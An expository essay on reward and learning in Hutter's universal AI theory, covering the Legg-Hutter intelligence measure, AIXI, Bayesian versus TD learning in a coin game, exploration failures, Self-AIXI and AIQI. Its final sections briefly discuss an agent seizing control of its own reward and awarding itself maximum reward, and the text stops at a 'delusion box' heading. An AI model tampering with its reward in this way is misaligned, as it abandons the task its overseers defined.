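# Reward and learning in universal definitions of machine intelligence

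## Agents, environments and rewards in Hutter's framework

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents acting in environments they do not know in advance. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, together with AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run in full. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the theory to define a measure of intelligence: the reward an agent can expect to collect, averaged over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure loosely to explain the terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", without trying to compute any agent's score.

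In Hutter's framework, the agent receives a reward at every step, a number that is high when things are going well. An agent can collect a lot of reward by learning from experience how its environment works and using that knowledge, or by doing the right thing from the first step because that behaviour was built in. This raises the question of whether a score based on reward measures learning, success, or both.

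Psychologists never settled whether human intelligence is a matter of learning or of success. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes W. F. Dearborn's definition, "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", which leaves the choice open. Legg and Hutter's own working definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is about success. In developing it, however, they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that intelligence seems to lie in adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows. The AI researcher Pei Wang makes adaptation part of the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts Wang's view that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. A machine that starts with all the right answers would therefore do well under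 Legg and Hutter's definition without yet having shown any intelligence under Wang's.

### The exchange between agent and environment

In Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, which is a symbol from a finite set such as left, right, up and down. The environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (whatever the agent senses) and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's version, the reward is a rational number between 0 and 1, so a percept might be (warm, 1.0) or (cold, 0.0). The history is the sequence of all percepts and actions so far, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r is a reward, a is an action and the subscript is the step.

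An agent, or policy, is a rule that takes a history and returns either the next action or probabilities for the possible actions. It is written π, and π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ given the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. The environment, written μ, is a rule that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next percept. Both rules may depend on the whole history.

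Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two computers, each reading the tape that the other writes. This arrangement is symmetrical until the reward is added. Hutter adds it because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, rather than the reverse. The environment may also learn from the agent, but only the agent is required to learn.

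Legg and Hutter illustrate the exchange between agent and environment with a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar in total, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the amount won is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are badly biased, another guess may be better, and an agent that keeps track of the results can discover this and change its guess.

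### How reward becomes a score

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on when the count stops. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936, and the explorer stays ahead from then on. Whether the exploration was worthwhile depends on the relative weight of early and late reward.

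Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that supplies this whole set-up, commonly handles the problem with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward's worth for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95 the agent in effect looks about 20 steps ahead. That will not do for a universal measure, Legg and Hutter argue, because for every such horizon some task needs a longer one, and because they want one definition instead of a family of them with a dial. They put the condition on the environments. Only those environments qualify whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then

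V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The E stands for "expected value". The value of π in μ is the total reward that π collects in μ, averaged over all the ways the exchange could go, and it is never more than 1.

This condition lets each environment set the timing of its rewards, and the timing determines how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Suppose that a correct guess in the coin game earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that the total cannot exceed 1. With fair coins, "always one" has a value of 1/2 and random guessing a value of 1/3. If both coins are biased to land heads nine times in ten, "always two" has a value of 0.81. An agent that begins with "one" and needs three rounds to notice the bias gets only about 0.26, because most of the reward is available in those rounds. If the rewards start at 0.01 instead and shrink by 1 per cent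 a round, the total still cannot exceed 1, but the same agent gets 0.79.

To cover a wide range of environments, the measure includes every computable environment that meets the condition on rewards. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already depend on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favours simple explanations should therefore score higher on average, and it will if simple environments carry more weight.

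To make "simple" exact they use Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

The complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the computer U print x. U is the reference machine, in effect the language the programs are written in. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin-toss results almost always has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the complexity of its number in a numbered list of all environments.

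The measure, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence and write with the Greek capital upsilon, puts these pieces together:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum Σ runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward. Each term is agent π's value in μ multiplied by one half to the power of μ's complexity, and the total is π's universal intelligence. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one of 10 bits. The weight does not depend on difficulty. A very complex environment may give full reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal in it, including doing nothing.

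*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes Υ as a measure of performance in decision making and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify its weights. No program can compute K for every input, so Υ is a definition that a test could at best approximate, and Legg and Hutter present it as such.

### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI came before the measure. Hutter's rule for its next action, with the letters changed to match those above, is

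aₖ = argmaxₐ max_π Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · Vₖ(π, q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a possible environment, a program that exactly reproduces every past percept when given the agent's past actions. Vₖ(π, q) is the total reward from step k to the end of the agent's lifetime if policy π interacts with q. The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) weights each program by its length, and Σ adds the weighted totals over all such programs. For each possible action a, max_π takes the highest sum that any policy starting with a can achieve, and argmaxₐ selects the action for which that sum is highest. AIXI maximises future rewards, but past rewards also affect its choice because they are part of the history that a program must reproduce to be included in the sum.

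AIXI has the highest possible Υ by construction. An agent's Υ is its expected value in an environment drawn at random, where each environment's probability is its weight in Υ, so simpler environments are more likely. (The weights add up to less than one, so some draws produce no environment and count as zero.) AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this expected value. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) state that the intelligence of a policy equals its value in the weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI's top rank is to be expected, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from Hutter's equations for AIXI, but it holds only if the agent and the tester use the same reference machine.

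Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI has the best average performance but can lose in particular environments. Hutter gives an example in which losing is unavoidable. In one environment, choosing 1 as the first action brings full reward forever, and choosing 0 brings none. A second environment swaps the two. An agent that does not know which environment it faces must fail in one of them, because its first action fixes all later reward before it can learn anything.

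### Why a reward signal

The informal definition refers to goals, which need not be streams of numbers. Legg and Hutter start from the premise that an agent needs some sort of goal. They accept that an agent without one might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. The difficulty is how the agent finds out what its goal is.

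A test of general ability needs agents to which the tester can give new goals, so building a single goal into each agent is not enough. Humans can easily give each other goals through language, but requiring language would assume a high level of ability before the measuring has begun. It would also exclude animals such as dogs and cats, to which tasks are hard to explain. Animal psychologists reward the behaviour they want with food, and Legg and Hutter apply the same method to machines. They give their reward channel the simplest meaning they can find, a signal of how good the agent's present situation is.

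Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as partly built in and partly communicated. It is fixed in the narrow sense that the agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but open in a broader sense because the environment can attach reward to winning at chess, solving a puzzle or anything else. To set a new task, the tester only has to specify a new environment. A single object, μ, therefore represents both the task and the world in which the agent performs it. Legg and Hutter grant that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and gives the reward.

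Legg and Hutter mention a drawback of this method in their discussion of animal testing. When reward is the only instruction, "solving the task, and simply learning what the task is, become confounded". A rat that fails in a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not yet have learned that getting through the maze earns food. Legg and Hutter advise interpreting such results carefully, and they adopt the method anyway because it is general. But Υ adds up rewards from the first step on, so an agent that is slow to grasp the task can get the same score as one that grasps it at once and performs it poorly.

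### A definition with no term for learning

Υ has no symbol for learning. The agent π can be any function from histories to actions, and Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of √e and a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The function never changes, so whatever the agent learns shows only in how its actions vary with the history. For example, an agent that guesses the number of heads when two coins are tossed could follow the fixed rule "say one, unless double heads have come up suspiciously often, in which case say two", and it would be fair to call that agent a learner.

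Υ therefore gives the same score to a learner and to a look-up table that lists the learner's action for every history. The philosopher Ned Block had used such a table to argue against the Turing test, since it would pass for intelligent without any intelligent processing inside. Legg and Hutter reply that this does not matter to them, because a table that succeeds across a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to define. Leike and Hutter later made the point precise for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. They consider an agent that follows a table of AIXI's responses to all histories of up to k steps, then repeats one arbitrary action. If k is large enough, this agent's score comes as close to AIXI's as one likes. The table would have to cover every possible history up to that length, so one could say that it stores the results of learning in fixed form.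 The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no method for filling it in, since AIXI is not computable.

Researchers in this tradition nevertheless describe AIXI as a learner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names universal learning as one of AIXI's two key elements, along with planning, and holds that most traits of intelligence are implicit in the demand to perform well in many environments. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) puts "learning" in quotation marks and uses it to mean conditioning the probabilities on what the agent has seen. Genewein and colleagues write that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture together with its training procedure, and scored by the average over a whole lifetime. To compare AIXI with a model that is already trained, one must first give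 AIXI the same training data.

These views are consistent if learning helps an agent reach a high Υ but isn't itself counted in Υ. Suppose the fair and loaded versions of the coin game have equal weight and the payments are slow. "Always two" scores slightly higher than the learner with loaded coins but only 0.25 with fair ones, for an average of 0.53, while the learner averages about 0.65. With fast payments, the learner's average is only 0.38, well below 0.53. Legg and Hutter expect the wide range of environments in Υ to favour learners, as the mix of coins does when payments are slow. They rank Deep Blue, the chess computer, below a crude agent that only keeps a table of which action has been rewarded after which observation, because Deep Blue plays one complex game superbly but fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere. The argument for this ranking is informal, since nobody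 can compute either score, but the ranking is hard to dispute. Υ therefore measures success, and how much it reflects learning depends on which environments are in the sum and how soon they give rewards.

Reward has four roles here. First, it is evidence about the task. In the coin game, the observation shows how the coins fell, but only the reward shows that the task is to predict heads and not tails. Second, it is the agent's target, the quantity that AIXI's rule maximises. Third, in many practical learners it is a teaching signal, an input that a learning rule uses to change the agent. The crude table-keeping agent works like this, because each reward alters its stored statistics and therefore its next choice. Fourth, reward is the tester's score, which the agent need not use, aim at or even register. The program that prints the digits of √e still has a Υ, determined by the rewards its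 digits happen to earn.

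## How a universal agent learns from its rewards

AIXI tries to maximize its rewards and also treats them as evidence about its environment. It keeps a weight for every possible environment and learns only by changing those weights, which observations and rewards change by the same rule. It keeps no table of estimates for a reward to raise or lower.

### Rewards as evidence

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, write the rule for a version of AIXI whose candidate environments may involve chance:

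w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Here ν is one candidate environment, h is the history so far, a is the agent's latest action, and e is the percept that followed, which consists of an observation and a reward. The weight of ν before the percept, w(ν | h), is its prior, and its weight afterwards is its posterior. The term ν(e | h, a) is the probability ν assigned to the percept, and ξ(e | h, a) is the average of that probability over all candidates, weighted by their priors. A candidate's weight therefore doubles if it assigned the percept twice this average, and drops permanently to zero if it assigned the percept zero probability.

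The candidates in Hutter's original formula are deterministic programs. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes such a program as turning the agent's actions into a single string of alternating observations and rewards. One wrong reward therefore eliminates a program, just as one wrong observation does.

The rule for updating weights doesn't favour high rewards. A candidate gains as much weight for correctly predicting a reward of 0 as for correctly predicting a reward of 1. AIXI favours high rewards only afterwards, when it uses the new weights to work out which action has the highest expected total reward.

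Most reinforcement learning in practice works differently. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, separates model-based methods, which learn how the environment behaves and then plan with that knowledge, from model-free methods, which learn values or a policy directly. AIXI is model-based. A standard model-free method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward to come from each situation s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r, it makes a correction:

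V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor and α is a step size such as 0.1. The bracketed term is the difference between the value the agent expected from s and the value it has reason to expect after one more step. Reward acts as a teaching signal, because a higher r raises V(s) and makes an agent that acts on these estimates more inclined to return to s.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call model-free learning retrospective because the agent improves its policy using past data. They trace it to early experiments on animals and to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, roughly that an animal does more of what has worked. In their terms, AIXI learns prospectively because it predicts a future and acts on the prediction.

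### The Two Coins Game

The coin game from Legg and Hutter is small enough to work through with both kinds of learner. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only two environments. In one, the coins are fair and show 0, 1 or 2 heads with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In the other, each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, so the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. The agent starts with a weight of 0.8 on fair coins and 0.2 on biased ones, and it knows that a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Its best first guess is "one", with an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.46, against 0.33 for "two".

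The coins then show 2, 2 and 1 heads. To update, the agent multiplies each prior by the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to these results:

fair: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0250

biased: 0.2 × 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.32 = 0.0262

Dividing by the sum of the two gives biased coins a weight of 0.51. "Two" now has an expected reward of 0.51 × 0.64 + 0.49 × 0.25 = 0.45, and "one" has 0.41, so the best guess has changed to "two".

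The table shows the same three rounds for a TD learner that starts with the same expectations and uses a step size of 0.1. A guess doesn't affect later rounds, so the term for the next situation drops out of the learner's formula.

| | Bayesian: weight of biased coins | Bayesian: value of "one" | Bayesian: value of "two" | TD: value of "one" | TD: value of "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
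| After 2 heads | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| After 2 heads again | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| After 1 head | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The TD learner corrects only the estimate for the guess it made. When two heads come up, it lowers its estimate for "one" and leaves "two" at 0.33, although the coins show that "two" would have won. After three rounds it still prefers "one". A more elaborate model-free learner could do better by treating earlier tosses as part of its situation. The Bayesian agent learns more about the coins than the TD learner but earns less, because it happens to switch to "two" at the wrong moment, before the third toss. It loses all three rounds, while the TD learner wins the third.

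The Bayesian agent learned nothing from its rewards. Once it had seen the coins, both hypotheses assigned probability 1 to the same reward for its guess, so receiving that reward left their weights unchanged.

If the coins fall behind a screen, the rewards do become weak evidence about them. Suppose the agent guesses "one" three times and learns only that it lost the first two rounds and won the third. The probability of that sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 if the coins are fair and 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.32 if they are biased. The weight the agent gives to the coins being biased rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and "one" remains its best guess.

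The observations lose their advantage when the agent does not know which guesses are rewarded. Suppose one possible rule rewards correct guesses and another rewards wrong guesses, and the agent gives them equal weight at first. The coins fall the same way under both rules, so watching the tosses cannot show which rule holds. Until the agent learns the rule, knowing how the coins tend to fall does not help it choose a guess either. If two heads come up with probability p, guessing "two" has an expected reward of p under one rule and 1 − p under the other. These average to 1/2 whatever p is, and the same is true of every other guess.

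The agent can learn from a single reward whether wrong guesses are rewarded. Suppose it guesses "one" and the coins show two heads. If it receives nothing, wrong guesses are not rewarded. If it receives 1, they are, and the agent should try to guess wrong from then on. In that case, after tosses of 2, 2 and 1 heads, its best guess would be "zero", with an expected reward of 0.86.

### Why the two kinds of evidence do not separate

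In this example the tosses bear only on the coins and, once the agent has seen the toss, the reward bears only on the payoff rule. The chain rule of probability might suggest that such a division is always possible:

ν(o, r | h, a) = ν(o | h, a) · ν(r | h, a, o)

In every environment, the probability of an observation and a reward together equals the probability of the observation times the probability of the reward given that observation. Every environment therefore has an observation part and a reward part. An agent could then hope to learn about the world from its observations and about its task from its rewards.

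Whether learning divides in this way depends on the prior. Suppose the weight of each environment were the product of a weight for its observation part and a separate weight for its reward part. The probability of a whole history is also a product, of all the observation probabilities and all the reward probabilities. Prior times likelihood would then fall into two pieces:

[weight of observation part × observation probabilities] × [weight of reward part × reward probabilities]

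The posterior would again be a product, so rewards would never change the weights of the observation parts, nor observations those of the reward parts. Each part could still use all past signals as inputs to its predictions. The posterior in the coin game was a product because the game's coins and payoff rules had independent weights.

The universal prior weights an environment by the length of the shortest program that computes both its observations and its rewards. The two parts are not independent under this prior, because the program can use the same code for both. Suppose the observation part alone takes 200 bits and the reward part alone takes another 200, but the reward depends on something the observation part already computes, so 220 bits are enough for both. Independent weights would multiply to 2^(−400), while the universal prior gives 2^(−220). Environments whose parts share structure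 therefore carry far more weight than they would under independence, and evidence about one part shifts the weights of the other.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for the division between an agent's own policy and its environment. Under a Solomonoff prior, which also favours short programs, the policy and the environment always carry some information about each other. This matters to them partly because a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of dissimilar ones. Their proof does not cover observations and rewards, but a single program can serve both of those too.

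To see the effect in the coin game, suppose the agent now suspects that anyone who loads the coins will also reverse the payoff rule. It gives a weight of 0.76 to fair coins with the normal rule, 0.16 to biased coins with the reversed rule, and 0.04 to each of the other two combinations. Biased coins still have a total weight of 0.20, and so does the reversed rule. The tosses 2, 2 and 1 again raise the weight of biased coins to 0.51, but they now also raise that of the reversed rule from 0.20 to 0.43, before the agent has received any reward. Conversely, learning that the rule is reversed would by itself raise the weight of biased coins from 0.20 to 0.80.

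AIXI therefore does not learn its task in a separate stage. A reward can carry information about the world, and an observation can carry information about what leads to reward or, when rewards are only partial evidence of a hidden goal, about that goal.

### The good enough effect

In the coin game with the coins in view, the agent sees how they fell no matter what it guessed, so it learns as much from a bad guess as from a good one. In most environments, it sees only what follows from the action it took. Bayesian updating makes full use of the evidence the agent receives, but that evidence depends on the agent's actions. AIXI chooses its actions to maximize expected reward, so it explores only if it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as exploring gives up.

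The convergence results for Bayesian prediction have the same limit. In the standard result, which Catt and colleagues use, the predictions of the mixture ξ converge to those of the true environment with probability 1 along the history that a policy actually produces. AIXI therefore learns what follows from its own behaviour, but may never learn what would have followed if it had acted differently.

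Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal for this reason, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. The journal version is Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. Leike states the theorem for any class of environments that includes all the computable ones. For every agent that maximises expected reward under its weights, the class contains an environment in which the agent's value stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible from some step onwards. Value here means the reward from the present step onwards, discounted and rescaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 always has a value of 1/2.

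The proof uses only two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of 1/2 each time. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor in which every step gives a reward of 0, and the corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is long enough that all the rewards beyond it can add at most 1/t to the agent's value. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that enters at step 100 gets no reward for 90 steps, and all later rewards together add at most 0.01 to its value.

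In this environment, which we call μ, the agent never explores again after some step t₀. Suppose instead that it explored forever. Its true value at each entrance would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. Since its predictions about its own course become accurate, its estimate of that value would have to shrink towards zero too. But μ is deterministic and the history never contradicts it, so μ's weight never falls below its starting value. Because the agent can always get 1/2 in μ by staying, its estimate cannot shrink towards zero. If μ started with a weight of 0.1, for example, the agent's best plan would always have an expected value of at least 0.05.

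A second environment is identical to μ up to t₀, but exploring after t₀ gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step. The agent's history is the same as in μ, so it keeps choosing to stay. It receives 1/2 per step when it could receive 1, and it can't learn this without exploring, which it no longer does. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

The agent in this example updates correctly, and from t₀ on it receives exactly the rewards it would have received in μ. The theorem is also consistent with AIXI having the highest Υ, because under AIXI's weights one more trip down the corridor loses more on average than it gains. Genewein and colleagues, including Orseau, describe Universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of machine intelligence, and one thing understood about it is that it can fail to discover a simple and valuable fact about its world.

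AIXI's weak point is gathering evidence. Leike discusses a theorem of Hutter's that supports this diagnosis. If another policy produces a history that explores enough for optimal behaviour to be learnable, AIXI learns to behave optimally on that history. In some restricted classes of environments, AIXI can also learn to do this on its own histories. For example, if it looks further ahead as it ages, it can do so in environments with finitely many states where it can always get from any state to any other. Exploring such an environment takes a fixed number of steps, and these become a vanishing share of the future that the agent cares about.

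One remedy, Thompson sampling, keeps the same updating but changes how the agent acts on its weights. The agent draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. In the corridor example, the environment with the hidden payoff keeps its weight as long as nothing contradicts it, so the agent will eventually draw it and explore. Knowledge-seeking agents explore because they pursue information instead of reward.

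Guaranteed exploration can be fatal, however. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents which meet the strictest standards of long-run optimality die with certainty, because an agent that keeps trying everything will also try fatal things. The standards don't count this loss, because they compare the agent only with the best that is still possible from its present position. An agent stuck forever in a trap that gives no reward therefore has a shortfall of zero. AIXI's reluctance to explore is defensible in a world with traps, but it means that an agent can have the highest possible expected reward without learning how to do well in its environment.

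### Prediction in place of planning

AIXI learns about its environment, but it does not learn how to act. At every step it searches through all possible futures from scratch to find the best action. Catt and colleagues consider this wasteful. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of searching. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, which it keeps alongside the mixture of environments, ξ.

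For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the total reward to expect if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest figure, which can only match or improve on its predicted behaviour. The action then enters the history, and the weights of the policies change:

ω(π | h, a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

The weight of policy π is ω, and the fraction compares the probability that π gave to the chosen action with the average over all policies. Policies that would have made the same choice gain weight. The next prediction therefore includes the improvement, and the next choice can improve on it again. Rewards do not appear in this formula. They affect the policy weights only through the agent's choice of action, so Self-AIXI learns to act by predicting its own choices.

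*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as an extreme case in which the interaction of a self-model and an environment model entirely replaces planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likens Self-AIXI's gradual refinement of its value estimates to TD learning. The two are only partly alike, because in TD learning a reward corrects a value estimate directly, whereas in Self-AIXI it changes the weights of environments, from which the agent then calculates values.

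Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall against AIXI goes to zero on the histories Self-AIXI produces. Its shortfall in Υ, recalculated with the updated weights, also goes to zero. In experiments with computable approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in two.

The proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI requires that Self-AIXI's own policy be among the policies in ζ. It also requires that the gap between Self-AIXI's expected reward and the optimum not be too much larger after an untried action than along its usual course. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this second condition holds except in exotic cases. Even if it does, a Self-AIXI that converges to AIXI also acquires AIXI's tendency to explore too little, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* notes that Self-AIXI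 must still ensure adequate exploration.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further and remove the environment model. Their agent, AIQI, has hypotheses about the return, which is the discounted total of the rewards over the next H steps. Given a history and an action, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the possible returns, which are rounded to a fixed number of levels. AIQI weights these hypotheses by Bayesian updating and normally takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

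The agent must predict at every step, but a return becomes known only after H steps. Kim and Lee solve this problem by rotating among N predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor handles every N-th step, so the previous return it needs is always complete by its next turn.

AIQI's hypotheses can use observations as inputs, but their weights change only when a return comes in. If AIQI considered only two hypotheses in the coin game, one with the winning chances of fair coins and one with those of biased coins, it would be in the same position as the player behind the screen. After the tosses 2, 2 and 1, it would give biased coins a weight of 0.23 rather than 0.51. The full AIQI also considers hypotheses that use earlier tosses, but it would still need rewards to learn which are right.

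In exchange, AIQI has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. For any tolerance ε, however small, Kim and Lee show how to set up AIQI so that in every environment of the class, its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, their conditions allow at most one random step in 2,000 and require returns over 149 steps. The proof depends on the random steps, which give every short sequence of actions some chance of being tried at any time. AIQI would therefore eventually enter the corridor that AIXI avoids. Kim and Lee also cite a result of Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no agent without randomness can meet this standard for any tolerance below 1/4.

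The guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one. AIXI's must include the true environment, while AIQI's must include the true probabilities of its own returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Reflective oracles resolve this circularity in theory. They are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI, whose original assumptions they call unjustified, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth. If Self-AIXI occasionally acts at random, it comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum, and the condition on untried actions is no longer needed.

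AIQI loses the ability to learn from behaviour that is worse than its own could be. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in short episodes. In a two-step version, playing action 1 twice earns 1, playing 1 and then anything else earns nothing, and any other opening earns 0.3. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a player who, after opening with 1, plays 1 again only 15 per cent of the time. In that record, opening with 1 earns 0.15 on average and every other opening earns 0.3. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so it avoids the opening needed for the full reward. An agent that models the environment can learn the payoff rule from the same record and play 1 twice.

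## Where the reward is computed

In the coin game, the player gets no reward for two heads until somebody looks at the coins, decides that the player has won, and pays out. Legg and Hutter concede, in answering critics of their definition, that the same is true of the world at large. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and the universe contains no notion of reward for particular agents.

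The reward function could be defined as part of the environment, part of the agent, or a third component between the two. Legg and Hutter consider placing it in the agent because human rewards seem to arise internally, like the pain of touching something hot. They reject this option for their measure because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum at every step, much as a person might take drugs. They consider the third option, a separate goal system, more accurate, but they treat it as part of the environment because that is enough for their purposes.

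### A goal system between agent and world

With a separate goal system, a percept takes two steps to produce. The world moves to a new state s and returns an observation. The goal system g then reads the state and issues the reward, in the simplest case by a fixed rule:

r = g(s)

Making the goal system g part of the environment doesn't change any agent's value. For any world and any g, there is a single environment μ that returns the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, and nothing else about the environment affects an agent's value. But this removes the distinction between a new task, which changes only g, and a new world.

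μ alone also doesn't determine the goal system. Suppose a player guesses the results of fair coin tosses behind a screen and learns only whether each guess won. If a croupier ignored the coins and decided each win by drawing lots with the same odds, μ would be exactly the same. Every agent therefore has the same value in both games, even though the rewards carry information about the coins only in the first game.

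Υ includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter find this condition natural for an artificial game such as chess but unreasonable to impose on the universe an agent lives in. A goal system would remove this difficulty because it can meet the condition whatever the universe does, by making the rewards it gives shrink fast enough.

In practice, programmers usually write the world and the goal system as one piece of code. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The program that simulates the cart also issues the reward, which amounts to how long the pole stays up. Even a reward of +1 for winning at Go depends on a decision by the developers. Go rules differ in rare cases about who has won, so AlphaGo's developers had to adopt a scoring rule that a computer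 could apply. Mathewson is concerned that an agent acting in the real world will find no reward function there, because nobody programs the real world.

### Control and location

Legg and Hutter object to putting the reward function in the agent because the agent would then control its own reward. Suppose two players of the coin game each decide their own rewards. One always guesses "zero" and gives itself the full reward every round. The other always guesses "one" and gives itself the full reward only when it is right. With fair coins, the first player is right a quarter of the time but has a value of 1, while the second is right half the time and has a value of 1/2.

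An agent that gives itself full reward whatever happens can do so in every environment, so its Υ equals the sum of all the weights. This is higher than AIXI's Υ, because AIXI fails to collect the full reward in many environments. Any other agent could reach the same score by adopting the same reward rule, without changing its actions. Υ would then measure how much an agent rewards itself rather than how capable it is.

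Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treat whatever an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. It also includes the machinery that computes reward, even if that machinery is inside the robot's casing or the animal's skull, because reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still find them hard to get, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

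The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argues instead that reward belongs to the agent. Mathewson describes a line of research that takes this position. The environment only moves from one state to the next, and the agent internally evaluates what has happened. Such an agent can enter a world for which nobody has written a reward function. But it cannot rewrite its own reward function during its lifetime, because an outer process resembling evolution builds that function.

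This research and Sutton and Barto's textbook therefore agree that the part of the system that selects actions must not be able to edit the reward function. They differ mainly in what they call the "agent", which is the whole organism in the research and only its decision-making part in the textbook. This difference matters for testing because, as Mathewson points out, external reward allows a fair comparison of several agents against one standard, and internal reward does not. Two animals with different tastes may be equally good at getting what they want, but nobody can rank them by adding up the satisfaction each one feels. Putting reward inside the agent describes an animal more naturally, but a measure like Υ needs reward to be outside the agent, as in the textbook.

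That boundary is a convention, however, and it doesn't prevent an agent from gaining control of what lies outside it. If an agent finds a way to set its rewards as it likes, then by Sutton and Barto's rule the reward function has become part of the agent.

### The delusion box

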